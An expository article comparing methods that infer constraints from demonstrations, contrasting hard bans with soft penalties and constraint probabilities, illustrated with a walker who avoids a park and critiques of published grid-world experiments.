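# Soft and probabilistic constraint models that infer avoidance as a cost

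## Avoidance, cost and prohibition in learning from behaviour

Constraint inference is the branch of machine learning in which a program uses a record of what someone did to work out what that person will not do. The program starts with a set of demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of situations and actions, and an assumption about the demonstrator's goal. When the demonstrator passes up an option that would have served the goal better, the program looks for a restriction that explains the omission. Engineers want such a method because people follow many rules that nobody has written down in a form a machine could use, such as how much distance to leave when merging on a wet motorway.

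Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) illustrate the idea with a cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Two bridges lead to a goal, and a robot trains in a simulator that includes only their positions. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, so an expert takes the longer route over the upper one. A robot trained only for speed takes the lower bridge. A program that also uses the expert's longer route as evidence can infer that the robot should avoid the lower bridge, even without any information about the lion.

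That inference leaves open how strong the avoidance is. The expert gave up some time to avoid the lower bridge, but nobody can tell from the demonstrations whether the expert would have given up much more. Some models assume the bridge is closed, while others assign the avoidance a strength. The choice matters when someone applies the learned restriction to a new situation, where the avoided thing may be worth far more.

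### Decision processes and their constrained form

Nearly all of this work describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For someone walking across a town, the states could be street corners, the actions the streets leading off them, and the reward minus one for every minute on foot.

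A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states visited and actions taken in one complete run. Its total reward, $R(\tau)$, is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximises the expected total of a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) reports that Kalman posed an early version of the inverse problem for control systems in 1964, and that Ng and Russell brought it to Markov decision processes in 2000. The problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. The textbook *Principles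 of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same expert's behaviour.

The constrained version of the model adds a cost function $c$, which attaches a second number to each state and action, and a cost limit $\alpha$, also called the budget. The agent now solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(\tau)] \le \alpha,$$

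where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy $\pi$ produces. Suppose costs are never negative. If the limit is zero, even a small chance of incurring a cost pushes the average over the limit, so the agent must never touch anything costly. Anwar and colleagues call this a hard constraint, and they call any limit above zero soft.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the technical name for most of the work on constraint inference, infers a cost function from behaviour while taking a nominal reward as given, usually something simple like "get there quickly". Researchers assume this reward because they lack a better one. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) concede that an observer can hardly tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or doing both, so they fix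 the reward and infer only the constraint. As a result, every shortfall in nominal reward counts as evidence of a restriction. If a walker takes a longer route because it passes a good bakery, a learner whose nominal reward covers only travel time will infer an aversion to the shorter street instead of an attraction to the bakery.

Even when the reward is fixed, more than one constraint can explain the same behaviour. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) draw three forbidden regions that explain the same demonstrated path equally well. They usually prefer the smallest region that still accounts for the path's detour.

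### The maximum-entropy choice model

People do not always take the best route, so the learner needs a model of imperfect choice. The dominant model in this literature comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues sought to model drivers' route preferences from noisy data.

They begin with features, which are countable properties of a trajectory such as minutes travelled or left turns made. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. The principle of maximum entropy picks the most spread-out of them, the one that assumes least beyond those averages. To find it, maximise the entropy $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ while holding the average of the features $\phi(\tau)$ at its demonstrated value and the probabilities at a sum of one. With a multiplier $w$ for the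 features and $\nu$ for the sum, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 + w^\top \phi(\tau) + \nu = 0,$$

and therefore $p(\tau) \propto \exp(w^\top \phi(\tau))$. The weights $w$ play the part of a reward per unit of each feature, so the result reads

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}.$$

A trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward, where $\beta$ is the choice precision. When $\beta$ is zero the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the agent approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry absorb $\beta$ into the scale of the reward, which is harmless as long as one remembers that each extra unit of reward then multiplies the odds of a trajectory by $e$, about 2.7.

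Fitting the weights means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the feature count in the demonstrations minus the count the model predicts, so fitting stops when the two counts match. The exponential formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, researchers use a related method called maximum causal entropy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on the exponential formula from the 2008 model.

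### Inferring a ban from the routes nobody took

The simplest way to explain why a demonstrator avoids something is to treat it as forbidden. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Any path that has a lower cost than the demonstrated one and respects all the known constraints must then break an unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. They preferred hard constraints to penalties because an autonomous car must avoid collisions absolutely, and because a hard constraint carries over between tasks with different goals. Their method had no principled way to tell which of the possible constraints was the most likely.

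Scobee and Sastry supplied one by putting bans into the maximum-entropy model. A constraint $C$ is a set of state-action pairs that may not occur, and a trajectory that contains one gets probability zero. For $N$ independent demonstrations with a known nominal reward, the likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ allowed by } C]}{Z(C)},$$

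where $Z(C)$ sums only over the trajectories that remain allowed. The rewards are fixed, so a ban can affect this number in just two ways. If any demonstration breaks it, the whole product is zero. If none does, $Z(C)$ shrinks and the likelihood goes up. When the nominal model expects a share $p$ of trajectories to pass through the banned option, $Z$ falls by the factor $1-p$ and the likelihood rises by the factor $(1-p)^{-N}$. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most expected traffic without touching any traffic that occurred.

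Left free to combine bans at will, this rule would prohibit everything the demonstrator did not happen to do. Scobee and Sastry prevent that by adding bans one at a time:

1. Start from the nominal model with no constraints. The candidates are single states, single actions and single features.
2. For each candidate, compute the share of trajectories that the current model expects to touch it at least once.
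3. Discard candidates that any demonstration touches, and add the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Measure how much closer the predictions have come to the demonstrations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. If the gain is no more than a set threshold, drop the last candidate and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The greedy procedure may not find the best combination, but it is guaranteed to remove at least about 63% as much traffic as the best set of the same number of bans.

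The threshold determines what counts as a ban. From the likelihood formula, the gain from banning an unused option is $-\ln(1-p)$. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, which corresponds to $p \approx 9.5\%$. The algorithm will therefore accept as a candidate any option that no demonstration uses but that would appear in more than roughly one in ten trajectories under the current model. This test does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but with more demonstrations, a permitted option is less likely to go unused by chance. An option that unrestricted agents would use 9.5% of the time goes unused in ten demonstrations with probability 0.37, and in a hundred with probability below one in 20,000. That fits their results on a nine-by-nine grid with known constraints, where false bans became rarer as demonstrations accumulated and more common as the threshold dropped.

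With 100 demonstrations on that grid, the algorithm found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Hardly any sensible route to the goal would use that move, so banning it did not change the behaviour, and this kind of learner cannot detect a rule that has no effect on behaviour.

The researchers then tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers mapped their paths onto a grid of cells one foot square. The nominal reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. This is a good design because it replaces a guess about the goal with a measurement. The algorithm banned cells in the middle of the obstacle. It did not ban every obstacle cell, but the bans it chose made all of them unlikely to be visited. It also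 banned three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle at the risk of more spurious bans.

The method was fairly successful at locating what people avoid, but the result does not show how much they would have put up with to avoid it, since the task never changed and nobody stood to gain more by stepping over. The method could not have used such information anyway, because its only hypotheses about an option are "allowed at the nominal reward" and "impossible". If people avoid an option often enough and without exception, the likelihood of a ban rises whatever their reason, and the method does not consider mild aversion as an alternative explanation. A single exception rules the ban out. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this requirement of no exceptions as a drawback and suggest softening it.

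### Dislike and prohibition

Whether a prohibition is the right description depends on how the demonstrator behaves as the stakes rise, where the stakes are the nominal reward given up by avoiding an option. A dislike is an aversion with a finite threshold: the demonstrator mostly avoids the option when the stakes are below it and mostly takes the option when they are above it. A prohibition is a rule that no benefit in the range considered outweighs, so the demonstrator keeps avoiding the option even at the top of that range, apart from slips.

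The phrase "in the range considered" is necessary. A driver who would never run a red light to save ten minutes may well run it with a bleeding passenger in the back seat. Running the light is a prohibition for this driver if the range covers only ordinary errands, but a very strong dislike if it includes emergencies. No finite set of observations could establish that nothing would ever tempt someone to do what they avoid.

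Dislike and prohibition are facts about a demonstrator, while a hard constraint is the part of a model that represents a prohibition by giving the option probability zero. A hard constraint can also represent a physical limit. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car must stay under 100 km/h because of the law and under 4 m/s² of acceleration because of the engine, and both limits go into the same kind of set. But a driver can break the speed limit and cannot exceed the engine's limit, whatever the reward. Because speed limits can be broken, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) open *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* by asking whether people keep to them in an emergency.

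If we observe a demonstrator at only one level of stakes, a strong enough dislike looks just like a prohibition. To tell them apart, we need to observe the demonstrator at different stakes or have some other evidence.

### What "soft" means

Models that allow violations go by the name "soft", and the word covers at least four different things.

Glazier and colleagues treat a soft constraint as a penalty. They define the demonstrator's reward as the nominal reward minus a non-negative residual, $R^{C} = R^{N} - R^{R}$, and estimate the residual from the demonstrations. This definition makes avoidance a dislike, because the penalty for each violation is in the same units as the reward for the goal and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

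Gaurav and colleagues use "soft constraint" to mean a limit on average cost. Their example is the instruction to use no more than 3 units of energy. As a hard constraint, this limit applies to every trajectory, whereas as a soft constraint it applies only to the average. Three trips that use 1, 2 and 6 units therefore satisfy the soft constraint, although the last one uses twice the limit. Gaurav and colleagues argue that hard constraints are a poor fit for stochastic environments because the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero.

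A frequency limit restricts how often the cost may exceed the threshold, $P(c(\tau) > \alpha) \le \delta$. *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) treats this as a separate kind, called a probabilistic constraint. Meeting the frequency limit does not guarantee meeting the average limit, or vice versa. The three trips above exceed the energy threshold one time in three, so they fail a 10% frequency limit. Nine trips at 3 units and one at 100 meet that limit, but they average 12.7 units, more than four times the average allowed.

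A model can also be soft because the learner is uncertain about the constraint. Anwar and colleagues assume that the true constraint is hard, but they train a neural network that outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each state and action, where values near 1 mean "allowed". Liu and colleagues interpret such values as the probability that an action is feasible. On that interpretation, a 70% chance that a place is forbidden reflects incomplete evidence about a ban that either exists or does not. With enough of the right evidence, the probability should move towards 0 or 100%, whereas more evidence about a penalty of eight minutes only makes the estimate of its size more precise.

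The labels in the papers do not reliably indicate which kind of constraint is meant. Glazier and colleagues use "soft constraints" in their title, but Gaurav and colleagues describe the same work as learning probabilistic constraints, which they say do not match the soft constraints of constrained decision processes. A claim that a model has learned a "soft constraint" is incomplete unless it specifies whether that means a penalty, an average limit, a frequency limit, or a constraint probability.

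### A walker, a park and a detour

One small case is enough to compare all of these models. A walker goes from the same start to the same destination every day. The route through a park takes 10 minutes and the detour around it takes 14. The nominal reward is minus the number of minutes, with a choice precision of one per minute, and the stakes are 4 minutes. Without any constraint, the maximum-entropy model predicts the park with probability

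$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10}+e^{-14}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.982,$$

or on 98.2% of walks. The demonstrations consist of 100 walks. The walker took the park on 2 of them and the detour on the other 98.

The unconstrained model gives that sequence of walks a probability of about $10^{-171}$, so something is keeping the walker out of the park. A ban on the park fits even worse, because the two crossings make the sequence impossible under it. If the walker had taken the detour all 100 times, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have banned the park at once, with a gain of 4.02 against a threshold of 0.1. Someone who crosses on 2% of days on average has about a 13% chance of going 100 days without crossing. The same habit would therefore lead the algorithm to ban the park in about 13% of 100-day records and leave it unrestricted in the rest, whereas a penalty of just under eight minutes per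 crossing would reproduce the 2% rate.

The record contains only the routes. It doesn't include the reasons for the two crossings, or any day on which going through the park would have saved more than four minutes.

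## Maximum-entropy soft constraints as penalties

The walker crossed the park twice, which rules out a ban on the park but is consistent with a penalty for crossing it. Glazier and colleagues proposed a model with such penalties in 2021, called MESC-IRL (maximum-entropy inverse soft-constraint learning). They kept Scobee and Sastry's starting point but replaced each ban with a penalty that applies every time the avoided feature occurs in a trajectory.

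### From bans to prices

MESC-IRL describes each step by its features. The grids that Glazier and colleagues used for testing have 81 cells, eight moves (four straight and four diagonal) and three colours (blue, green and none), which makes 92 features. Every step involves exactly one cell, one move and one colour. The nominal reward is a weighted sum of these features: −4 for a straight move, about −5.7 for a diagonal one, and 10 for reaching the goal. The penalties are a second list of 92 weights, none of them negative, and the learner subtracts them from the first:

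$$R^{C}(\tau) = w^{N}\cdot\phi(\tau) - \lambda\cdot\phi(\tau).$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ counts how often each feature occurs in trajectory $\tau$, $w^N$ holds the nominal weights and $\lambda$ holds the penalties. A diagonal move into a blue cell costs the usual 5.7 plus separate penalties for the cell, the move and the colour. Any of these penalties may be zero.

The nominal weights never change, so the learner adjusts only $\lambda$. With a choice precision of one, the maximum-entropy model gives a trajectory the log-probability

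$$\log P(\tau) = w^{N}\cdot\phi(\tau) - \lambda\cdot\phi(\tau) - \log Z(\lambda).$$

Raising a penalty has two effects on this number. It makes the demonstrated trajectory less attractive, in proportion to how often the feature occurs in it. It also makes every rival trajectory with that feature less attractive, which shrinks $Z$. The derivative of $-\log Z$ with respect to a penalty is the number of times the model predicts the feature, so the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

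$$\nabla_{\lambda} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi(\tau)].$$

The learner raises a feature's penalty when the model predicts more of that feature than the demonstrations contain, and lowers it when the model predicts less. It stops when, for each feature, either the counts agree or the penalty is zero and the next update would make it negative. Apart from the requirement that penalties stay at or above zero, this is the method of Ziebart and colleagues with the sign reversed and part of the reward specified in advance.

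Giving the learner part of the reward keeps it from penalising everything the demonstrator left alone. Suppose a third street would take the walker 30 minutes. It appears in none of the 100 walks, but the nominal reward already predicts it on only about two walks in a billion. The predicted and observed frequencies almost match, so the penalty on that street stays at zero.

### The price of the park

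The park is different, because the nominal reward predicts 98.2 crossings in 100 walks and the record contains 2. With a penalty of $\lambda$ minutes on crossing, the model's prediction becomes

$$P(\text{park}) = \frac{e^{-10-\lambda}}{e^{-10-\lambda}+e^{-14}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda-4}}.$$

The gap between the prediction and the record closes as the penalty rises:

| Penalty (minutes) | Predicted crossings in 100 walks | Predicted minus observed |
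|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 7.89 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −1.8 |

Setting the prediction to 2% gives the exact answer, $\lambda = 4 - \ln(2/98) = 7.89$. The first 4 minutes of the penalty cancel the time saved by crossing the park, and alone would leave the walker equally likely to cross or not. The other 3.89 minutes raise the odds against crossing to 49 to 1.

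The penalty is in minutes because it shares an exponent with travel time, whose weight is already known. Glazier and colleagues point out that this automatically scales the penalties to the nominal reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has to estimate every weight at once, so it has no known weight to set the scale. A penalty of 7.89 minutes implies that the walker would cross the park half the time on days when doing so saved 7.89 minutes. The record contains no such days, so this is a prediction, and it depends on the assumed choice precision of one per minute.

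The estimated penalty also depends on a handful of events. One crossing instead of two would have put it at 8.60 minutes, and four would have put it at 7.18. With no crossings, the predicted count is above the observed count at every finite penalty, so the gradient always points upward and the penalty grows for as long as the program runs. The final value then depends on when somebody stops the program, unless the programmer adds a term that holds penalties down. MESC-IRL treats a ban as an infinite penalty, but a finite penalty estimated from a record without violations reflects the stopping rule more than the demonstrator.

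### Tests on simulated grids

All the evidence for MESC-IRL comes from simulated demonstrators. To compare it with Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, Glazier and colleagues used the same single grid, with hard constraints and moves that always succeed, and drew 10 independent sets of 100 demonstrations. The comparison required yes-or-no answers, so they converted each penalty into a constraint probability and counted anything at or above 0.6 as a ban. They then measured the false-positive rate (how often the learner reported a constraint that did not exist) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations. In the workshop version, they report that MESC-IRL outperformed the older algorithm on this grid when there were few demonstrations and did about equally well when there were many, even though it learned penalties and the true constraints were hard.

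The soft-constraint experiments used random grids with the start and goal at least eight moves apart. Each grid had six blue cells, six green cells and six randomly chosen constrained cells, and every penalty was 50. The experiments were run in a deterministic version and in a non-deterministic one, where each action had a 10% chance of failing and producing a random move. Each again used 10 sets of 100 demonstrations. The false-positive rate and the divergence both fell as the number of demonstrations grew, and with the most favourable margin for error, the learner almost never inferred a constraint that did not exist.

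Setting every penalty to 50 limits what these results can show. A straight step costs 4, so one violation costs as much as twelve and a half steps. Avoiding a constrained cell usually costs far less. The agent can get around a single cell by replacing two straight moves with two diagonal ones, at an extra cost of about 3.3. With a choice precision of one, the odds against walking through the cell would be about $e^{47}$ to 1. If the true penalty were 20, they would still be about 18 million to 1. A hundred demonstrations would look the same in both cases, so a learner could hardly tell a penalty of 20 from one of 50, or either from a ban.

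Random slips help a little. If a failed move is equally likely to go in any of the eight directions, a step taken beside a constrained cell has a 1.25% chance of landing in it. The expected loss is about 0.6 at a penalty of 50 and 0.25 at a penalty of 20. A careful planner would stay farther from the cell at the higher penalty, but only where two routes are nearly equal in length.

The grids can't show whether an estimated penalty is close to the true value of 50, and neither the false-positive rate nor the divergence measures this. The tests show that MESC-IRL can find where the penalties are and reproduce the behaviour they cause. Testing whether it can also recover their size would require penalties of different sizes, including some close to the cost of the detour. Glazier and colleagues draw an example grid with costs of various sizes, but they fixed the cost at 50 in all their experiments.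 They also ran the hard and soft cases separately, so they didn't test whether MESC-IRL can distinguish forbidden features from penalized ones in the same grid.

### Constraints that the learner missed

In the 2022 paper, Glazier and colleagues count false positives but not false negatives, which are real constraints that the learner fails to find. They do this partly to compare their results directly with those of Scobee and Sastry, who reported only false positives. Glazier and colleagues also argue that false negatives are misleading, because demonstrations contain little or no information about places that no sensible route would visit. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the ban on one diagonal move for the same reason.

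This is a fair objection to counting every missed constraint, but it is easily met by counting only those that change the demonstrator's route. Missing a constraint in the middle of the best path is a real failure, and leaving out all false negatives hides such failures along with the harmless misses.

The earlier versions did count false negatives. In the workshop paper, Glazier and colleagues describe a strong decrease in false negatives as demonstrations accumulate and say that the learner rarely underestimates existing constraints. The decrease looks weaker in their plots. The axis for the false-negative rate runs from 0.08 to 0.0975 in one setting and from 0.082 to 0.096 in the other, so the rate can have fallen by at most about a fifth.

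Whether 0.08 is a good rate depends on the denominator, which they describe only as the number of constraints. If they mean the true constraints, the learner underrated fewer than one in ten. If they mean all 92 features, it underrated more than seven. That would be most of the true constraints, since these grids contained six constrained cells plus whatever colours and moves carried a penalty.

### Moving the penalties to another grid

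In their last experiment, Glazier and colleagues tested whether penalties learned on one grid help with learning on another. They learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on a base grid, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the constrained cells, and collected 50 new demonstrations. One learner started with the penalties from the base grid, and another started from scratch. Over 50 random grids, the learner that started with the base grid's penalties reached a higher reward, matched the new demonstrations more closely and converged faster.

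Some of that advantage may come from more data, since the learner that started with the old penalties had 100 demonstrations in total and the other had 50. A fairer comparison would have given the second learner 100 demonstrations from the new grid, or tested the old penalties without any new demonstrations.

Within a single grid, a cell's colour never changes, so a learner can explain the avoidance of six blue cells with one penalty on blue, six penalties on the separate cells, or any mixture of these. All of these explanations predict the same routes in that grid. Their predictions differ only in a new grid, where the colour has moved and a penalty on the old position is wrong.

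The fitting procedure favours the colour over the individual cells. If all weights start at zero and change at the same rate, the weight on blue ends up six times as large as the weight on each cell, because it receives the combined gradient of all six. This helps when the demonstrator objects to blue, but if they object only to those six places, the fitted weights still penalise blue.

### A psychological model of the trade-off

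In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, a companion to the work on MESC-IRL, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) aimed to build agents that weigh goals against rules as people do, including the ways people depart from strict rationality. They kept the penalty learner and added a second stage that uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a model from psychology.

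In this theory a person who is deciding attends to one aspect of the options at a time, and attention jumps between aspects at random. Glazier and colleagues illustrate it with a student who chooses between salad, a burrito and vegetable pasta, with scores for taste of 1, 5 and 2 and scores for health of 5, 1 and 3. At each moment:

1. The student attends to taste with probability 0.55 or to health with probability 0.45.
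2. Each dish gains or loses according to how it compares with the average of the others on that aspect. A moment spent on taste gives the burrito +3.5, the pasta −1 and the salad −2.5.
3. The gain is added to the preference built up so far, of which about 90% carries over from the moment before. Similar dishes also hold each other back.
4. The student stops after a fixed time, or when one dish reaches a threshold.

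The agent's options are the possible moves from its current cell, and the two aspects are the nominal world and the world with learned penalties. A move's score on each aspect is the probability that the corresponding policy would choose it. For comparison, Glazier and colleagues built a simpler agent that samples its move from a weighted average of the two policies.

In the walker example, the nominal policy crosses the park on 98.2% of days and the policy with the penalty crosses on 2%. If the nominal policy gets a weight of 0.3, the averaging agent crosses on about 31% of days. Suppose the agent that accumulates preferences deliberates for three moments, with nothing carried over incorrectly or forgotten. It then crosses only if its attention falls on the nominal world at least twice, which happens 21.6% of the time. Accumulating preferences favours whichever aspect has the larger weight.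 In both agents, however, the weight overrides the learned penalty. The policy with the penalty already balances minutes against the park, and mixing in the nominal policy counts the minutes a second time.

Glazier and colleagues prove that decision field theory can produce patterns of choice that averaging cannot. Their example is the compromise effect, the tendency to choose a middling option over two extremes. If one policy gives three moves the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the other gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, no weighted average makes the middle move the most likely, but decision field theory can. They also prove that the theory can reproduce any distribution of choices if it may use as many aspects as there are options. This makes the theory flexible, but it also means that no observed distribution of people's choices could show it to be wrong.

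They then tested the agents in 100 random non-deterministic worlds, with 200 demonstrations in each. The agent that used decision field theory took shorter paths, broke fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties than the averaging agent.

None of this involved human data. An optimal planner generated the demonstrations, and the measures were path length, violations and penalties, which show how well an agent performs, not how closely it resembles a person. Someone prone to the compromise effect might well do worse on all of them. Glazier and colleagues list experiments with human decision makers as future work. The description "human-like" in the title is therefore based on the theory's record in psychology, and the paper offers no evidence that people trade off rules and goals on these grids as the agent does.

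### When chance affects the outcome

The exponential formula can mispredict choices when outcomes are random. Suppose the walker can also take a bus, which needs 5 minutes on half of all days and 25 on the rest. The average is 15 minutes, against 14 on foot by the detour, so a walker with a choice precision of one should take the bus on about 27% of days. The trajectory formula weights each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward. This gives the 5-minute ride so much weight that the formula predicts the bus on more than 99.9% of days, as if the walker could choose how long the ride takes. A learner that used this formula would need to infer a 9.3-minute penalty on the bus to explain the 27% rate, even though the walker has no aversion to the bus.

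Maximum causal entropy removes this error. It measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, given its current state, and averages over chance events separately. Glazier and colleagues say their solution adapts this principle, though the probability they print is the trajectory formula. According to Liu and colleagues, McPherson and co-workers applied causal entropy to constraint learning in small discrete worlds in 2021. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to continuous states and actions.

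Their agent maximises nominal reward plus a bonus for causal entropy, subject to the condition that its features match those in the demonstrations. To enforce the condition, they attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to each feature, and the value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the expectation averages over chance. The multipliers enter exactly as the penalties do in MESC-IRL. The learner alternates between improving the policy and updating the multipliers, which rise for features that the policy shows more often than the demonstrator and never fall below zero. Baert and colleagues prove that this converges when states and actions are few enough to list. For larger problems they let a neural network invent the features. The penalties then no longer attach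 to things with names, such as a colour or a street, and nobody can read off what the demonstrator is avoiding.

They tested the method on a grid, on five simulated robots and on a motorway task built from recordings of German traffic. When they raised the probability that the agent's action would have no effect on the grid, their method lost only a little reward and gained only a few violations, while two methods that rely on ordinary entropy deteriorated more. With the robots, the best setting left no violations for three of the five, but the one that balances a pole still broke its constraint in 11% of time steps. On the motorway, their method beat the others by a wide margin. No method could eliminate violations there, because some cars were already breaking the rule when the recording began.

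It is unclear whether any of this concerns dislikes, because Baert and colleagues set the tolerance $\alpha$, which would allow soft constraints, to zero in every experiment. In the 2025 journal version, they write that the method supports both hard and soft constraints in theory, but that their experiments have "exclusively involved hard constraints". Taken literally, the printed update with a tolerance above zero would keep raising a penalty until the policy showed the feature less often than the demonstrator did, by the amount of the tolerance. The learner would then be stricter than the demonstrator. Setting the tolerance to zero avoids this problem, but the multipliers in these experiments are then trade-off rates in form only. Each has to be large enough to stop the violations, and nothing in the data limits how much larger it could be.

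### Methods from 2026

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) keeps the causal entropy of the maximum-entropy model but drops the separate penalty. Its learner raises the estimated values of demonstrated actions and keeps the values of other actions lower, averaging over its uncertainty about which states are safe. Undemonstrated actions become unlikely but not impossible, so the agent can still find a way back after entering a state that is probably unsafe. The drawback is that a single value now covers both reward and safety. For the walker, the learner would rank the park below the detour but would not estimate the aversion itself in minutes.

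*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* introduces the other method, MOCI, which infers preferences and constraints together. It assumes several types of demonstrator with different preferences but the same hard constraints. MOCI sorts the trajectories by type, fits feature weights for each type by matching feature counts, and then bans unvisited cells one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry do. In the main test, one simulated expert preferred grass and another preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. Over 50 runs with two types of expert, about 87% of the cells that MOCI banned were actually forbidden, and it found about 95% of the forbidden cells.

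MOCI comes closer than MESC-IRL to separating dislike from prohibition, because it represents dislike as a negative weight and prohibition as a ban. But the data do not always determine which of the two explains why something was avoided. In the test with grass and rocks, MOCI gave water negative weights for both experts and also banned it. It also banned several ordinary cells only because no expert had entered them.

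The programmer draws the boundary by setting a threshold for how much a ban must improve the fit. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* warns that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm will treat a passable tile that the experts merely disliked as a wall. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, a single visit rules out a ban, so the walker's park, with two crossings, could only be a dislike. If the walker had instead made 100 detours and never crossed the park, it would be a candidate for a ban, but MOCI fits the preference weights before it considers bans. If those weights explained the avoidance so well that the model gave crossings a probability below 1% per day, a ban would improve the average log-likelihood by at most about 0.01. That is the lowest threshold the paper suggests, so the park would remain a dislike.

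## Probability that an avoided thing is forbidden

A penalty of 7.89 minutes predicts how often the walker will cross the park. Someone deciding whether a delivery robot may use the park would probably ask, more simply, how likely it is that the park is off limits. Several methods give a constraint probability, or its reverse, the probability that an option is allowed, but the results are hard to compare because the methods compute different quantities. From the same 100 walks, one method gives a 95% probability that the park is forbidden and another gives 99.96%, while applying Bayes' rule directly to a fixed ban gives zero.

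### Measuring a penalty against the spread of rewards

When Glazier and colleagues convert MESC-IRL's penalties into constraint probabilities, they measure each penalty against the spread of rewards in the environment. They wanted numbers that allow comparisons between environments with different reward scales and that express how confident the learner is in each constraint. Let $\sigma_N$ be the standard deviation of the nominal rewards and $\sigma_C$ the standard deviation after the learner has subtracted its penalties. The pooled standard deviation is

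$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_N^2+\sigma_C^2}{2}},$$

and a transition with penalty $\lambda$ is forbidden with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda-\sigma)/\sigma}}.$$

This is a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and passes one half where the penalty equals $\sigma$. Glazier and colleagues centred it there so that small penalties would get small probabilities. But a penalty of zero still gives $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. Since penalties are never negative, this is the lowest probability the formula can produce, even for things the demonstrator does all the time.

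Solving for the penalty gives $\lambda = \sigma\,(1+\ln\frac{p}{1-p})$. With a cut-off of 0.6, a penalty therefore counts as a ban once it exceeds about 1.4 standard deviations, and with a cut-off of 0.7, once it exceeds about 1.85. On the grid from Scobee and Sastry's work, a cut-off of 0.6 gave the best results overall. Above 0.7, there were even fewer false positives, but the learner's behaviour matched the demonstrations less well because it treated too few states as forbidden. Glazier and colleagues used the same grid to compare the cut-offs and to compare the two algorithms, so 0.6 may suit that grid better than other grids. They regard the cut-off as an evaluation tool that a deployed system wouldn't need.

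Within one fitted model, $\sigma$ is the same for every feature, so a more strongly disliked feature always gets a higher probability of being forbidden. The formula cannot represent a feature that is strongly disliked but certainly allowed. It also does not include the number of demonstrations, so ten demonstrations and ten thousand give the same probability if they lead to the same penalties. The probability is therefore a poor measure of confidence. It describes how large a penalty is compared with the usual differences in reward.

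The walker shows how far this can be from a probability of being forbidden. Treat each route as a single transition, so that the nominal rewards are −10 and −14 and their standard deviation is 2. The penalty of 7.89 minutes changes the first reward to −17.89, and the pooled standard deviation comes to 1.97. The penalty is four times that, which gives a probability of 95%. Other walkers, with other penalties, would get these results:

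| Penalty for crossing (minutes) | How often the walker crosses | Probability that the park is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% of days | 27% |
| 2 | 88% of days | 57% |
| 4 | 50% of days | 86% |
| 7.89 | 2% of days | 95% |
| 20 | one day in 9 million | 92% |
| no upper limit | never | 86% |

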